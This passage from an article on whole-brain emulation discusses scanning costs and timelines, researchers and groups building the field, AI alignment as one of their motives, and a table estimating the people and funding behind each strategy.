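An 80-fold improvement in proofreading makes the whole project only about 25 to 38 times cheaper. Imaging then accounts for more than half the cost, so even free proofreading would cut the remainder by slightly less than half. The next large saving has to come from another step, such as swelling the tissue so that cheaper light microscopes can image it. With that and protein barcodes from the nonprofit E11 Bio, Max Schons thinks a mouse brain might take about five years and $100 million. The barcodes give each neuron its own color so that software can follow it, but they do not measure the membrane proteins that Dalrymple wanted to count.

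People disagree about how far this acceleration will go. *A path to human autonomy* predicts that, with AI's help, a complete synapse-level scan of a human brain will exist by the mid-2030s, and a working emulation perhaps two years later. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs a project that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, so the prediction requires a scan roughly 36,000 times larger within about seven years of the NIH scan. That might happen if AGI arrives early and takes over the work, but it is much too fast for current tools.

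### The field builders

Most people trying to build up emulation as a field are not following any of these plans. In Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 survey, AI alignment comes third among the reasons for pursuing emulation, after scientific insight and testing treatments for brain disorders. The survey describes a hope for AI systems "whose native architecture mirrors our own", which might be easier to align with human values. Taken literally, that phrase fits brain-inspired AI at least as well as emulation, and brain-inspired AI is the route that most writers on AI risk feared most.

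Schons, one of the survey's coauthors, began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI. He hoped that AI containing human thought and behavior would act more in line with human values. By 2026 he was "less certain" of this because AI was advancing so fast, and he now puts more weight on emulations as scientific instruments. He also expects the first ones to combine data from many brains instead of preserving one person's memories and personality. Such an emulation could be very useful to medicine, but it wouldn't be a copy of any one person, so nobody could judge its character by that person's.

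Another coauthor, Isaak Freeman, still presents uploading as an answer to AI. According to Machine Heart's *Can We Outsmart AI by Uploading Our Minds?*, he argues that biological humans cannot keep pace with AI and that moving minds onto computers is the only viable way forward. He estimates that tens of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips could simulate a human brain within a decade, but expects collecting the brain data to take several decades and billions of dollars. On that timeline, the data would not be ready until long after most forecasters expect AGI.

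The groups overlap a good deal. Dalrymple credited the $100 billion estimate for his microscopes partly to Michael Andregg of Eon Systems, whose colleague Philip Shiu helped write the 2025 survey. Logan Collins presented the X-ray method at the workshop where Dalrymple spoke. He has kept refining it and now thinks it could reach 27-nanometre resolution.

The Carboncopies Foundation has a different motive. Its group updating the 2008 roadmap says its goal is to reproduce a brain's functions, including "consciousness, memories, and personality." Carboncopies does not say that AI sets a deadline for this work. Its argument for emulation as a hedge depends on scaled-up AI costing more than human researchers, and the foundation expects to know within a few years whether it does.

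### People and money

The next table gives rough estimates of how many people work on each position and how much money funds that work. The estimates leave out people who only find a position appealing.

| Position | People working on it | Money behind it | Money it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash program before AGI | Probably none full-time | Little or none | $120–500 billion |
| Halt AI, then enhance or upload people | A few dozen, mostly on the halt | Probably millions of dollars a year | No overall estimate |
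| Humanlike AI without a copy | A handful at Conjecture in 2023, plus scattered individuals | Perhaps a few million dollars | Hundreds of millions or more |
| Emulation built by AGI | No dedicated group | Almost none | About $10 billion, after AGI |
| Building the emulation field | Fewer than 500 | Low tens of millions of dollars a year | Tens of billions for a human |

The figures for humanlike AI come from a reader's guess about Conjecture, and those for the halt are guesses based on MIRI's size. MIRI (2024) reported just over two years of reserves in its end-of-year update and put off a formal fundraiser. It prioritized policy and communications, so very little of that money could have gone to uploading. Yudkowsky and Soares say that human enhancement deserves far more investment than it gets, and offer to introduce researchers to funders.

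Field building has by far the most people behind it, and its next step is the only one in the table that a single wealthy donor could easily fund. Schons thinks about $100 million could produce a well-tested emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a young fish's, within three to eight years. The money would pay to record and scan many animals using the same methods, and to track how their brains change as they learn. If the project succeeded, researchers would know which details an emulation can leave out, at least for a small brain.
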